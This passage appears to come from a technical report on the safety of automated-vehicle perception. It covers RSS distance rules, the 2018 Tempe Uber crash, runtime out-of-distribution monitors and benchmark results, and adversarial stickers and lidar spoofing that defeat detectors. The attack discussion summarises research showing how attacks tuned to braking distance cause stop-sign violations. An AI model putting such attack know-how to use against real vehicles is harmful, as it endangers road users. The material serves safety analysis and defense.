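The saving in test data is much more sensitive to correlation between subsystems. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labeled images a developer would need to show that perception is safe enough. On their most favorable assumptions, a single system needs 1.5 trillion images, while two independent subsystems need 52 million, which is demanding but conceivable. With a correlation of just 0.01, the number rises to 37 billion. A developer who wants to claim Mobileye's reduction therefore needs evidence about joint failures, which separate tests of each subsystem cannot provide.

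### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Even with good perception, the car needs to know how much distance to keep. Mobileye's researchers proposed a set of formal driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rule for following another car assumes the worst plausible case. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes more gently. The minimum gap is

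v₁ × t + ½ × a × t² + (v₁ + a × t)² / (2 × b₁) − v₂² / (2 × b₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the reaction time, a the rear car's highest acceleration, b₁ the braking it can guarantee and b₂ the hardest braking of the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. For two cars at 50 km/h, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 6 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s², it is about 14 meters.

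Similar rules cover lane changes, intersections and pedestrians. The 2017 paper proves that no collisions occur if all road users obey these rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that verifies the steps of a mathematical proof, to confirm that the rules for following another car and braking prevent collisions within the model of how cars move.

These proofs use the true positions and speeds of the cars, but a real car can apply the rules only to the output of its perception system. If perception places the car ahead at 14 meters when it is actually at 9, the ADS satisfies the rule with a gap that is 5 meters too short. If perception misses the car, the rule requires no gap. RSS requires a car to allow for road users who may be hidden behind a building or a parked bus, assuming plausible limits on their speed. This helps when the ADS has identified an area as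 hidden, but not when perception misses a pedestrian and marks the area as empty.

An error that looks small can also change what the rules require. In an example from the 2017 paper, an ADS drives at 30 m/s toward a stopped vehicle 150 meters away. If the vehicle is in the ADS's lane, the ADS must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If perception wrongly places the vehicle 5 meters to the side, the error is only about 3.3 percent of the distance, but the ADS determines that it doesn't need to brake.

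The creators of RSS recognize the problem and list sensing mistakes among the remaining causes of accidents. They want dangerous mistakes to occur less than once in a billion hours. To test this directly, they would have to record 3.3 million cars for a year, so they propose three subsystems with different technologies and a majority vote. A vote guards against false alarms as well as misses, whereas a car that reacts to any single subsystem would also brake for each one's phantom objects. They calculate that the probability of a dangerous mistake is at most

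6 × c × p²,

where p limits each subsystem's probability of a dangerous miss and of a dangerous false alarm. The factor c describes how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would if they were independent. If c is 1, each subsystem may fail about once in 77,000 cases, and testing takes on the order of 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

They argue that c should be small because the sensors have different weaknesses. Radar copes with bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in fog while lidar tends to report droplets as obstacles. They add that the car would drive slowly in such conditions.

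This is plausible for fog, but the paper gives no measured value for c, and c may not stay small as the sensors improve. If 5 percent of each subsystem's failures are shared with another, c is about 3,900 at the failure rate above. To meet the target, each subsystem could then fail at most once in about 300 million cases. Using three subsystems would reduce the testing needed by a factor of about three instead of 10,000.

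*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends RSS on different grounds. It argues that a sensing failure matters only if it prevents the car from complying with a safety model such as RSS. If the required gap is 14 meters, perceiving a car as 85 meters away when it is 80 meters away makes no difference. RSS can thus help engineers decide which perception errors to count, much as the braking measure of Kaul and colleagues does. Engineers still have to show that these errors are rare enough.

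### Inserting errors into planner tests

Engineers can also study the effect of perception errors by adding them to a simulation. A perception error model takes the true list of objects in a simulated scene and returns the list that a real perception system might have produced. *CoPEM* (2022) explains that such a model can shift or remove objects, and that its error rates can differ between zones, for example with more misses far from the car than directly in front of it.

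To model perception errors, engineers run their perception software on recorded drives, compare the output with reference data and fit probabilities to the errors. They then connect the model to the planner in a simulator and count how often the car crashes or brakes unnecessarily. In the simulator, the scene changes in response to the car's braking, which doesn't happen in a replayed recording.

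*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that the simulator does not have to produce realistic camera images or lidar data. The simulator also does not need to run the neural network, so engineers can run many more tests. In one example in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022), an error model's missed detections were similar to those of the lidar detector it replaced. In *PEM* (2023), Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues developed their models with the public nuScenes recordings and the open-source driving software Apollo. They compared cameras, lidar and a combination of the two in simulated drives, and the tests exposed limitations in the usual perception metrics.

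The same technique could improve the linking argument. Salay and colleagues suggest inserting hazardous sequences of misses into simulated approaches and counting the crashes. The resulting crash rate could replace their cautious assumption that every such sequence ends in a crash.

The error model has to reproduce how long misses last as well as how often they occur. If it decides at random for each frame whether to remove a pedestrian, it simulates every detector as if it were the harmless one that misses 5 percent of images at random, and the planner will pass. The error model also includes only the kinds of error that engineers found in their recordings and chose to model. A model that only shifts and removes objects would not have reproduced the best-documented fatal failure of an ADS, in which the car detected the pedestrian well before it hit her.

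### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

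| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
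| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system recognizes an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The car was traveling at about 71 km/h, or 20 meters a second, when radar first detected Herzberg from roughly 108 meters away. If it had reacted within half a second and braked at 7 m/s², the most Uber's software allowed, it could have stopped in less than 40 meters. By the time the system recognized the emergency, she was about 22 meters away, and the car would have needed 27 meters to stop even if it had braked fully at once. It hit her at about 63 km/h.

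The sensors worked, and the system reported no faults. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's tracking history. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

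Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. If, after that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software didn't brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving. It relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

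Much of this sequence would have passed a test that checked only whether perception had found an object near the right place. The stopped-car example of Salay and colleagues would not have covered it either, because they assume that once the detector finds a car, it gets everything else about the car right. To cover Tempe, developers would have to add a separate hazardous pattern, in which an object changes class several times within a few seconds. The danger of this pattern depends on the tracker. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its class changes, so the same classification errors would do less harm.

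Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). At that point the car was more than 75 meters away, about twice the distance it needed to stop. Uber made this assessment itself, and its engineers already knew the details of the crash.

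## Inputs unlike the training data

Uber's engineers had a recording of the failure when they revised their software, but a car on public roads also encounters objects and conditions that appear in none of its developer's recordings. An out-of-distribution input is one that differs from a network's training data. Developers cannot test all such inputs in advance, so safety frameworks call for a runtime monitor, a component that checks the inputs or outputs of perception while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm if something seems wrong.

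### New conditions, new objects and a changing world

A detector trained on daytime images may miss pedestrians at night. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the correct label for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists several causes. Rain or fog may be heavier than the designers expected, a worn camera mount may vibrate, or someone may import a car designed for American roads into Britain.

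Other inputs show a semantic shift, meaning they contain something that fits none of the training labels, such as a loose horse when the labels cover only pedestrians, cars and cyclists. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another stop sign, no harm is done, but if the network overlooks it, the vehicle may drive through the intersection without stopping.

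The world also changes after release. Abrecht and colleagues mention seasons, aging sensors, fashion and new technology, so unchanged software can perform worse over time. If a city gives an existing road marking a new meaning, p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes, which Hodge and colleagues call a concept shift. Because the images look the same as before, a monitor that compares them with the training data can't detect this shift.

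### Outside the training data or outside the ODD

An input can be unfamiliar to the network and still lie within the ODD, or the other way round. The white paper's Traffic Jam Pilot, which follows other vehicles on separated roads in dry daylight, allows all four combinations:

| | Similar to the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | An ordinary car ahead on a dry road | A carnival float ahead on a dry road |
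| **Outside the ODD** | Light rain, if the developers also trained the network on rainy recordings | Heavy snow, which none of the recordings contain |

Such mismatches are common. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that finds runways for landing aircraft. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in an existing training set, or 64 percent, fell inside the study's operational design domain (ODD).

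The boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) and the boundary of the training data need different monitors. An ODD monitor checks explicit rules about conditions such as rain, time of day and the type of road on the map, often using other sensors. Engineers can therefore verify it, and an authority can certify it. An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data, usually using statistics or another network.

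Neither kind shows directly whether perception is wrong. A network may recognize the carnival float as a vehicle, and it may miss an ordinary car after training on thousands of them. Dario and colleagues therefore distinguish a third kind, which checks the network's internal values or output for signs of an error. Many methods published as out-of-distribution detection belong to this third kind, and Dario and colleagues want them judged by the errors they catch.

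### Four weaknesses and the proposed checks

Wood and colleagues give four reasons why a neural network needs monitoring on the road, and propose checks for each. The examples here are invented:

| Weakness | Example | Check while driving |
|---|---|---|
| A network produces an output for any input and cannot detect unknown unknowns. | It labels a horse "cyclist", or reports nothing. | Look for new concepts in the input, such as new objects, behavior or rules. |
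| Training labels express full confidence, so the network tends to be confident even in unclear situations. | A vague shape in fog scores 0.95. | Look for new concepts, and treat the output on them as less dependable. |
| A network does not necessarily use meaningful features. | It relies partly on crosswalk stripes to recognize pedestrians, and misses people elsewhere. | Run "observers" that check whether the output is plausible and which parts of the image influenced it. |
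| Even a minor change in the distribution of inputs can change performance. | A replacement camera renders colors slightly differently. | Compare the distribution of inputs with that of the training data. |

They also want companies to keep collecting data and to search the fleet for biases, but that doesn't help a car that has just encountered the horse.

A component that checks for unknown unknowns has to distinguish new concepts from familiar ones, which the network could not do, so the check comes close to restating the problem. The white paper names some techniques for making this distinction but gives no target error rate for them.

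### How monitors detect trouble

**Plausibility checks**, the simplest method, reject output that makes no physical sense, such as a pedestrian four meters tall or a parked car that jumps sideways between two images. Dario and colleagues include checks for labels that flip and for objects that suddenly disappear. A check for flipping labels could have raised an alarm in Tempe. Plausibility checks do not help if the network never reports the object, because an empty road is plausible.

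Distance from the training data can be measured with simple image statistics. Dario and colleagues measure the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in each image. Their monitor rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than in about 99 percent of the training images. This should work for thick fog or a failing camera. It would probably miss a horse in daylight, since the image as a whole has normal brightness and a normal number of edges.

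To detect new objects, researchers often compare a network's internal values for an input with those for the training data, for example by measuring the input's distance to its 50 nearest neighbors. Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so the monitor raises an alarm when the copy differs greatly from the original. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake of Borg and colleagues, uses this method.

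**Confidence scores** use the network's own output. A classifier first computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax function converts these scores into values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)).

The simplest monitor raises an alarm if the highest of these values is low. The energy score uses the same raw scores without dividing them among the classes:

E = −ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)).

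High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Two invented inputs show the difference:

| Input | Raw scores: pedestrian, car, cyclist | Highest softmax value | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian | 6, 2, 1 | 97.6% | −6.0 |
| Unfamiliar object | 2, −2, −3 | 97.6% | −2.0 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, which are the same in both rows. The unfamiliar object matches every class badly but matches "pedestrian" least badly, which is enough for softmax to assign that class 97.6 percent. Abrecht and colleagues therefore warn against reading softmax values as the probability that the classification is correct, since softmax presupposes that the object belongs to one of the known classes. A monitor with an energy threshold of −4 would flag the second input. However, an unfamiliar object may produce high raw scores, in which case both methods fail.

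An **ensemble** is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. If the networks disagree, the monitor raises an alarm. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by running the image through it many times, each time with a random selection of its internal units switched off. Both methods need extra computing time for every image.

The spread of estimates across networks shows what kind of uncertainty is involved. Suppose five networks each estimate the probability that a distant shape is a pedestrian. If all five give 50 percent, the image is probably ambiguous. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. If they give 95, 90, 50, 10 and 5 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the estimates differ because the networks' training did not determine the answer. This is epistemic uncertainty, which suitable training data could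 reduce.

Engineers can separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the average answer is 1 bit in both cases. The average entropy of the individual answers, which represents the aleatoric part, is 1 bit in the first case and about 0.5 bits in the second. The remaining uncertainty in the second case, about 0.5 bits, is epistemic.

Wood and colleagues suggest feeding aleatoric uncertainty to the driving function and using epistemic uncertainty to select new training data. An unfamiliar object should raise the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but only if the networks in the ensemble disagree about it. The correlated errors that Gottschalk and colleagues measured suggest that the networks will often agree on a wrong answer.

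### What the vehicle does after an alarm

SMIRK's monitor discards a pedestrian detection if the image looks unfamiliar, and the car then doesn't brake. That is defensible for a driver-assistance function, because the driver is watching the road and the designers want to avoid needless emergency stops. In a car without a driver, the planner should instead treat an unfamiliar object ahead as an obstacle until other evidence shows that it isn't one.

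Slowing down is the mildest response. The car that needed 23 meters to stop from 50 km/h needs only 10 meters from 30 km/h. It also has more time to collect images before it has to decide.

The car can instead give more weight to another sensor, for example by relying on lidar for a while if the camera image is blurred but the lidar data look normal. This requires an alarm that identifies the affected sensor. The approach helps less with a new kind of object, which may be unlike the training data of both sensors' networks.

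If the alarm persists, or the car has left its ODD, the ADS can ask a driver to take over or perform a minimal risk maneuver. But stopping in a lane is also dangerous, and a robotaxi that stops for every puddle can't provide a useful service. Wood and colleagues describe a "doer/checker" design, in which a checker takes over when the main function's output is no longer safe enough. They add that engineers must precisely specify the boundary between the two.

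Developers have to decide on these responses early. Hodge and colleagues note that adding a monitor affects the design of the whole system, because something has to receive the alarm and act on it in real time. The alarm should also be specific about location. A planner can steer around an unfamiliar patch of road 30 meters ahead, but if the alarm applies to the whole image, it can do little except slow down.

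### The price of a false alarm

Every monitor computes a score for how unusual an input is, and engineers choose the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. Two measures are common for comparing monitors.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

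FPR95 is a monitor's false-alarm rate at a single threshold, the one at which it catches 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the monitor also flags. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating requirements as a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, because nobody can test a requirement that a monitor be "robust".

An FPR95 of 5 percent sounds respectable. At 10 frames a second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour, and

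36,000 × 0.05 = 1,800 false alarms an hour,

or one every two seconds. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 really contains something unfamiliar. The monitor then catches 3 or 4 such frames an hour, and only about one alarm in 530 is genuine. To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours of driving, the rate per frame would have to be about 1 in 3.6 million.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. Three consecutive false alarms would occur only about 4.5 times an hour if they were independent, but they tend to cluster, because a strange reflection that triggers the monitor in one frame is usually still there in the next. Waiting for the third alarm also takes at least 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 meters. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) measures this trade-off for software that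 predicts how road users will move. It compares the average time until a false alarm with the delay in detecting a real change, which together are more informative about a drive than a rate per frame.

### Results on road-anomaly benchmarks

Most published results come from image collections with unusual objects on or near the road. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes the main ones. In Fishyscapes, some of the objects were added to street scenes synthetically. In RoadAnomaly21, part of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, the objects were present in the photographed scenes but fall outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard set of labeled street images.

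These benchmarks score individual pixels, so an FPR95 of 5 percent means that the detector flags 5 percent of ordinary pixels as anomalous, or about 100,000 pixels in a 1,024 by 2,048 image. Those pixels could form one patch of wet asphalt or a thousand specks, so the figure does not convert directly into alarms per hour.

The best methods have low false-positive rates. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan track for general anomalies, *LARAD* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 2.5 percent. On the Fishyscapes images of small objects lying on the road, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 0.06 percent.

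Anomalies are so rare that even a low false positive rate can be misleading. *ReinSeg* (2026) describes a lidar test with 1,960 scans and about 194 million points, of which 87,499 belong to anomalies. With an FPR95 of 1 percent, a detector that finds 95 percent of the anomalous points also wrongly flags 1 percent of the normal ones, so false detections would outnumber correct ones by about 23 to 1. Researchers therefore also report average precision, which falls as the share of false detections rises.

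The scores do not always carry over to other streets. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, compare five methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan and on the newer and larger ISSU benchmark. The table gives FPR95 for obstacles on the road, with ISSU results for methods trained on Cityscapes:

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan | ISSU, static subset | ISSU, temporal subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 0.1% | 68.9% | 87.9% |
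| UNO | 0.2% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| EAM | 0.5% | 93.4% | 98.3% |
| PixOOD | 0.3% | 5.1% | 10.8% |
| SAFe | 0.04% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

All five monitors look excellent in the first column, but on ISSU three of them have to flag most of the ordinary scene to catch 95 percent of the obstacle pixels. Training on ISSU's own data brought the false-alarm rates of these three below 2 percent on the static subset, but UNO and EAM stayed above 90 percent on the temporal subset. A false-alarm rate is therefore evidence only for the kind of street where it was measured, and a safety case needs figures from its own ODD.

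SAFe, which Delić and colleagues developed, performed best on obstacles. It takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 107 meters. It resets the anomaly score to the minimum wherever a second model identifies road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. This suppresses many false alarms, but if that model misclassifies a gray obstacle as road, SAFe resets the obstacle's score too.

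### A monitor on ordinary driving data

The benchmarks test whether a method finds unfamiliar objects. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) addresses how to recognize when a detector has missed a familiar kind of road user, which is closer to what a safety case needs.

The researchers used CenterPoint, an existing lidar detector, without changing it. Their monitor uses summary statistics of the detector's internal values over four successive frames to estimate whether the detector has missed something. A frame counted as an error if the detector failed to place a road user within 3 meters of its true position, considering only road users in a corridor 11 meters wide that reached 50 meters ahead. The researchers trained the monitor on 560 scenes from the public nuScenes recordings, tuned it on 140 others and tested it on 150 more. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained an error.

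| Method | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 0.44 | 96% |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames | 0.62 | 87% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.69 | 82% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.70 | 76% |

The detector's confidence was worse than chance at identifying frames with a missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because such frames tend to contain more objects, and so at least one that the detector finds with high confidence. Distance from the training data did somewhat better but was still a weak predictor of errors, as Dario and colleagues would expect.

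The monitor performed slightly better with four frames than with one, and the part that evaluates the sequence needs only 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But a car that slowed down at every alarm would slow down in three out of four error-free frames. Even with a threshold that catches only half the errors, the false-alarm rate was 24 percent, which at 10 frames a second would mean more than 7,000 false alarms an hour. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend their monitor as one signal among several, not as a safety mechanism on its own. They tested one detector on one dataset, and their monitor does not show which object is missing.

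These results are consistent with the good benchmark scores. A sofa on the highway looks different from everything around it, but a partly hidden cyclist who returns only a few lidar points barely affects the detector's internal values. In a safety case, the detection of sofas is therefore not enough evidence that the car will recognize its own perception errors.

### Another learned component to validate

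Most of these monitors are also trained on data, so a developer who adds one to compensate for a neural network's weaknesses has a second learned component to validate. Abrecht and colleagues note that when a network estimates its own uncertainty, the estimate has the same generalization problems as the network's other outputs. They add that calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, gets worse on data unlike the training data, which is where the monitor is most needed.

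Dario and colleagues propose judging a monitor by the dangerous outputs it blocks, the dangerous outputs it lets through and the good outputs it rejects. The last was a practical problem for SMIRK, whose monitor rejected far more correct detections than false ones.

Nobody can test a monitor on a random sample of objects that nobody has thought of. If a monitor catches 59 out of 59 independently chosen new kinds of object, the zero-failure calculation supports a claim, with 95 percent confidence, that it catches at least 95 percent of such kinds. But the test team would choose the 59 from the kinds it had thought of, so the claim would cover only objects of that sort.

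Simpler checks make sense wherever they apply. Engineers can verify a rule about rain or vehicle speed by conventional means, and a limit on the height of pedestrians needs no training data. These checks cover the edge of the ODD and implausible output well, but they don't recognize objects missing from the training data, such as a horse.

Another reply is to use different kinds of sensors. A lidar pulse reflects off a horse even if no network has learned about horses, and sensor fusion can flag the disagreement between lidar and camera. Yatbaz and colleagues remark that sensors added only for monitoring are not always worth their cost, but many automated vehicles carry lidar and radar anyway. The remaining problem is common-cause failure.

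Class-independent obstacle detection reduces the need to recognize objects. The car checks whether anything solid occupies the space ahead, for instance from lidar points well above the road surface, and avoids it. This is probably the strongest response to unfamiliar large objects, because the planner can brake without a label. The detector still needs a minimum object size, and at some settings the car will brake for steam or a plastic bag. Detection also gives little indication of what the object will do next, which was part of the problem in the Tempe crash, and it does not help the car interpret a new traffic sign.

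The newest approach uses large pretrained models, which have learned from far broader image collections than a carmaker's own recordings, so fewer things are new to them. Delić and colleagues compared conventionally pretrained image networks with networks from DINOv3, a model that learns from images without labels. The largest difference in average FPR95 on three validation sets was between a conventional network at 36.6 percent and a DINOv3 network at 3.4 percent, but their architectures also differed. PixOOD and SAFe, the two methods that did well on ISSU obstacles, both build on models of this family. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that links images and text, and reaches an FPR95 of 2.9 percent on SegmentMeIfYouCan's general anomalies without retraining.

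This is progress in finding strange objects, but it makes validation harder in one respect. The developer depends on a larger network, and often on someone else's training data, which it may be unable to inspect. Those data could include benchmark images, or very similar ones, and the test would then overstate how well the monitor handles something new. PixOOD also did much worse on ISSU's general anomalies than on its obstacles, with an FPR95 of 74 to 81 percent after training on Cityscapes. A developer who uses such a model still has to measure its false alarms and misses in the car's own ODD, and again whenever the model or the camera changes.

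## Deliberate attacks on perception

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make perception fail. For example, a printed pattern stuck on a stop sign can prevent the neural network that processes the camera's images from detecting the sign. People still recognize the sign, every component of the car works, and nobody has broken into its software.

### Between safety and security

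Wood and colleagues assign random faults, accidents and other passive adversaries to safety engineering, and people who intend harm (active adversaries) to security. For deliberate manipulation, they refer developers to a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which was still a draft in 2019. They say a developer who has dealt with faults and design weaknesses can declare the system safe "without manipulation".

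Their cybersecurity section lists sensor information, maps and positioning among the external data that Level 3 and 4 vehicles depend on. If someone compromises these data, the car will maneuver on false information, and the person inside will not be able to take over in time, or perhaps at all.

Most of the protective measures in that section, however, apply to data that a sensor has already recorded. They include secure boot, which lets only approved software start, and message authentication codes, which show who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. Suppose a sticker on a stop sign causes a car's perception system to miss the sign. The camera can authenticate its image and send it over an encrypted link to a computer with approved software, and the car will still drive through the intersection without stopping. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous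 Driving* (2019) describes the same gap for lidar. An attacker can send false light pulses into the sensor without touching it or interfering with the processing or transmission of its measurements.

The white paper does recommend one measure against such inputs, comparing what different kinds of sensors perceive, so that an attacker has to fool several at once. But its verification chapter gives no test for this measure. The chapter states that security testing uses the same methods as for driver assistance, and leaves those methods to the coming standard. Using the same methods is hard to reconcile with the warning about passengers who cannot take over, since a driver using a Level 2 system can still brake for a stop sign that the system misses.

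The appendix on neural networks addresses attacks more directly. It lists robustness against adversarial attacks among a network's performance indicators, and "adversarial perturbations" alongside weather and lighting among the attributes of the data. It sets no test or limit, and none of its 22 artifacts is specifically a record of tests against attacks.

Abrecht and colleagues connect the two disciplines by treating an adversarial patch as a triggering condition in the sense of ISO 21448, one that activates the network's brittleness and may keep the car from stopping. This gives the safety team a reason to look for the weakness, but the team still can't calculate how much risk it adds without knowing how often the triggering condition occurs.

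### Why test statistics do not cover an attacker

Suppose a detector misses one stop sign in a million, and 500 automated cars pass a particular sign each day. On average, one of them would miss the sign about every 2,000 days. If someone then attaches a pattern to the sign that defeats the detector every time, all 500 cars will miss it each day. The developer's tests did not reveal this weakness because none of the test signs carried the pattern, and testing ten times as many ordinary signs would not have revealed it either.

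In mathematical terms, ordinary tests estimate an average loss,

E[L(f(x), y)],

where x is an input, y the correct answer, f the network and L a measure of how wrong its output is. The worst-case formulation replaces the loss on each input with the largest loss that an attacker could cause:

E[max L(f(x + δ), y)], with the maximum over all δ in Δ.

Here δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For example, Δ could contain every change that alters each pixel by at most one brightness step, or every change within an area the size of a sticker.

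The two measures can differ enormously. Take a simple detector that adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by one brightness step, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically shifts by

√10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

If 10,000 changes of 0.01 each push the score in the same direction, the score shifts by 100. An attacker who chooses the changes this way would always defeat a detector that clears its threshold by 20, which random noise would practically never do. Deep networks are more complicated than a sum, but many respond to small changes enough like a sum to have the same weakness.

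### Empirical and certified robustness

Developers usually measure robustness by attacking their own network with the strongest methods they know. The result, called empirical robustness, is an upper limit on true robustness because somebody may later find a better attack. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which there is a mathematical proof that no change within Δ alters the network's answer. It is a lower limit, since a network may withstand attacks on inputs for which the proof fails. If a network classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly under the best known attack, and a proof covers 400 of those 600, its true worst-case accuracy on the 1,000 images lies between 40 and 60 percent.

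One way to obtain a certificate is randomized smoothing. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

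The guaranteed radius R is smaller than the change from 0 to 1 in a single color value of one pixel, which has size 1. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of its 7,500 color values by 0.5 has size 43, about 75 times the guaranteed radius. The certificate also takes a lot of computation. Showing with 95 percent confidence that p is at least 0.99 requires the network to give the same answer on 299 noisy copies of an image, which at ten images a second means about 3,000 runs a second. More noise would increase R but make the network less accurate.

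Other certificates are designed for patches. If a network gives the right answer no matter which two parts of an image the software covers, a suitable decision rule can guarantee that answer against any patch small enough to fit under one cover. This kind of guarantee suits stickers much better, but it requires running the network many more times and assuming a maximum patch size. Any such proof applies only to the network's output on particular images, so it does not extend to signs nobody photographed or show what the car will do.

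### From a fooled detector to a missed stop

Most researchers have attacked networks in isolation. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attack on a stop sign would make a car run it. They printed signs from three published attacks, filmed them from the roadside at distances from 45 meters down to 4, and ran four object detectors on the videos. They then used the resulting detection rates in a simulated car with a tracker, the planner from the open-source Apollo software and conventional controls.

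On the detectors alone, the most effective attack had an average success rate of 71 percent. In the simulation, the car stopped properly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per speed. The detection rates for that attack, on the detector YOLO v2, help to explain the difference:

| Distance | 4–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 100% | 100% | 71.3% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |
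| Altered sign | 58.2% | 90.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 71 percent success rate is the share of altered signs the detector missed, averaged over nine distance bands. Five of those bands lie beyond 20 meters, where this detector hardly ever finds a sign, altered or not. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for an ordinary sign is 66 percent. Between 10 and 20 meters, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

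Another detector, YOLO v3, still found the altered sign in 90 percent of images at 15 to 20 meters. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 meters to brake, so the tracker had registered the sign in time. Wang and colleagues then designed attacks around the car's braking distance and the apparent size of the sign, and the rate of stop-sign violations rose from zero to around 70 percent. The earlier absence of violations therefore shows that the first attacks had the wrong target more than it shows how well the car is protected.

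The simulation also favored the car because it removed detections at random, at the measured rate for each distance, whereas a real pattern may cause long runs of misses.

### Tests on commercial cars

Carmakers do not publish their networks, so an outside attacker has to develop a pattern on a public network and hope that it also works on the car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, tested this on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, and developed each on two public networks. They used only signs that each car could recognize, which gave 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign, and tested each combination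 three times.

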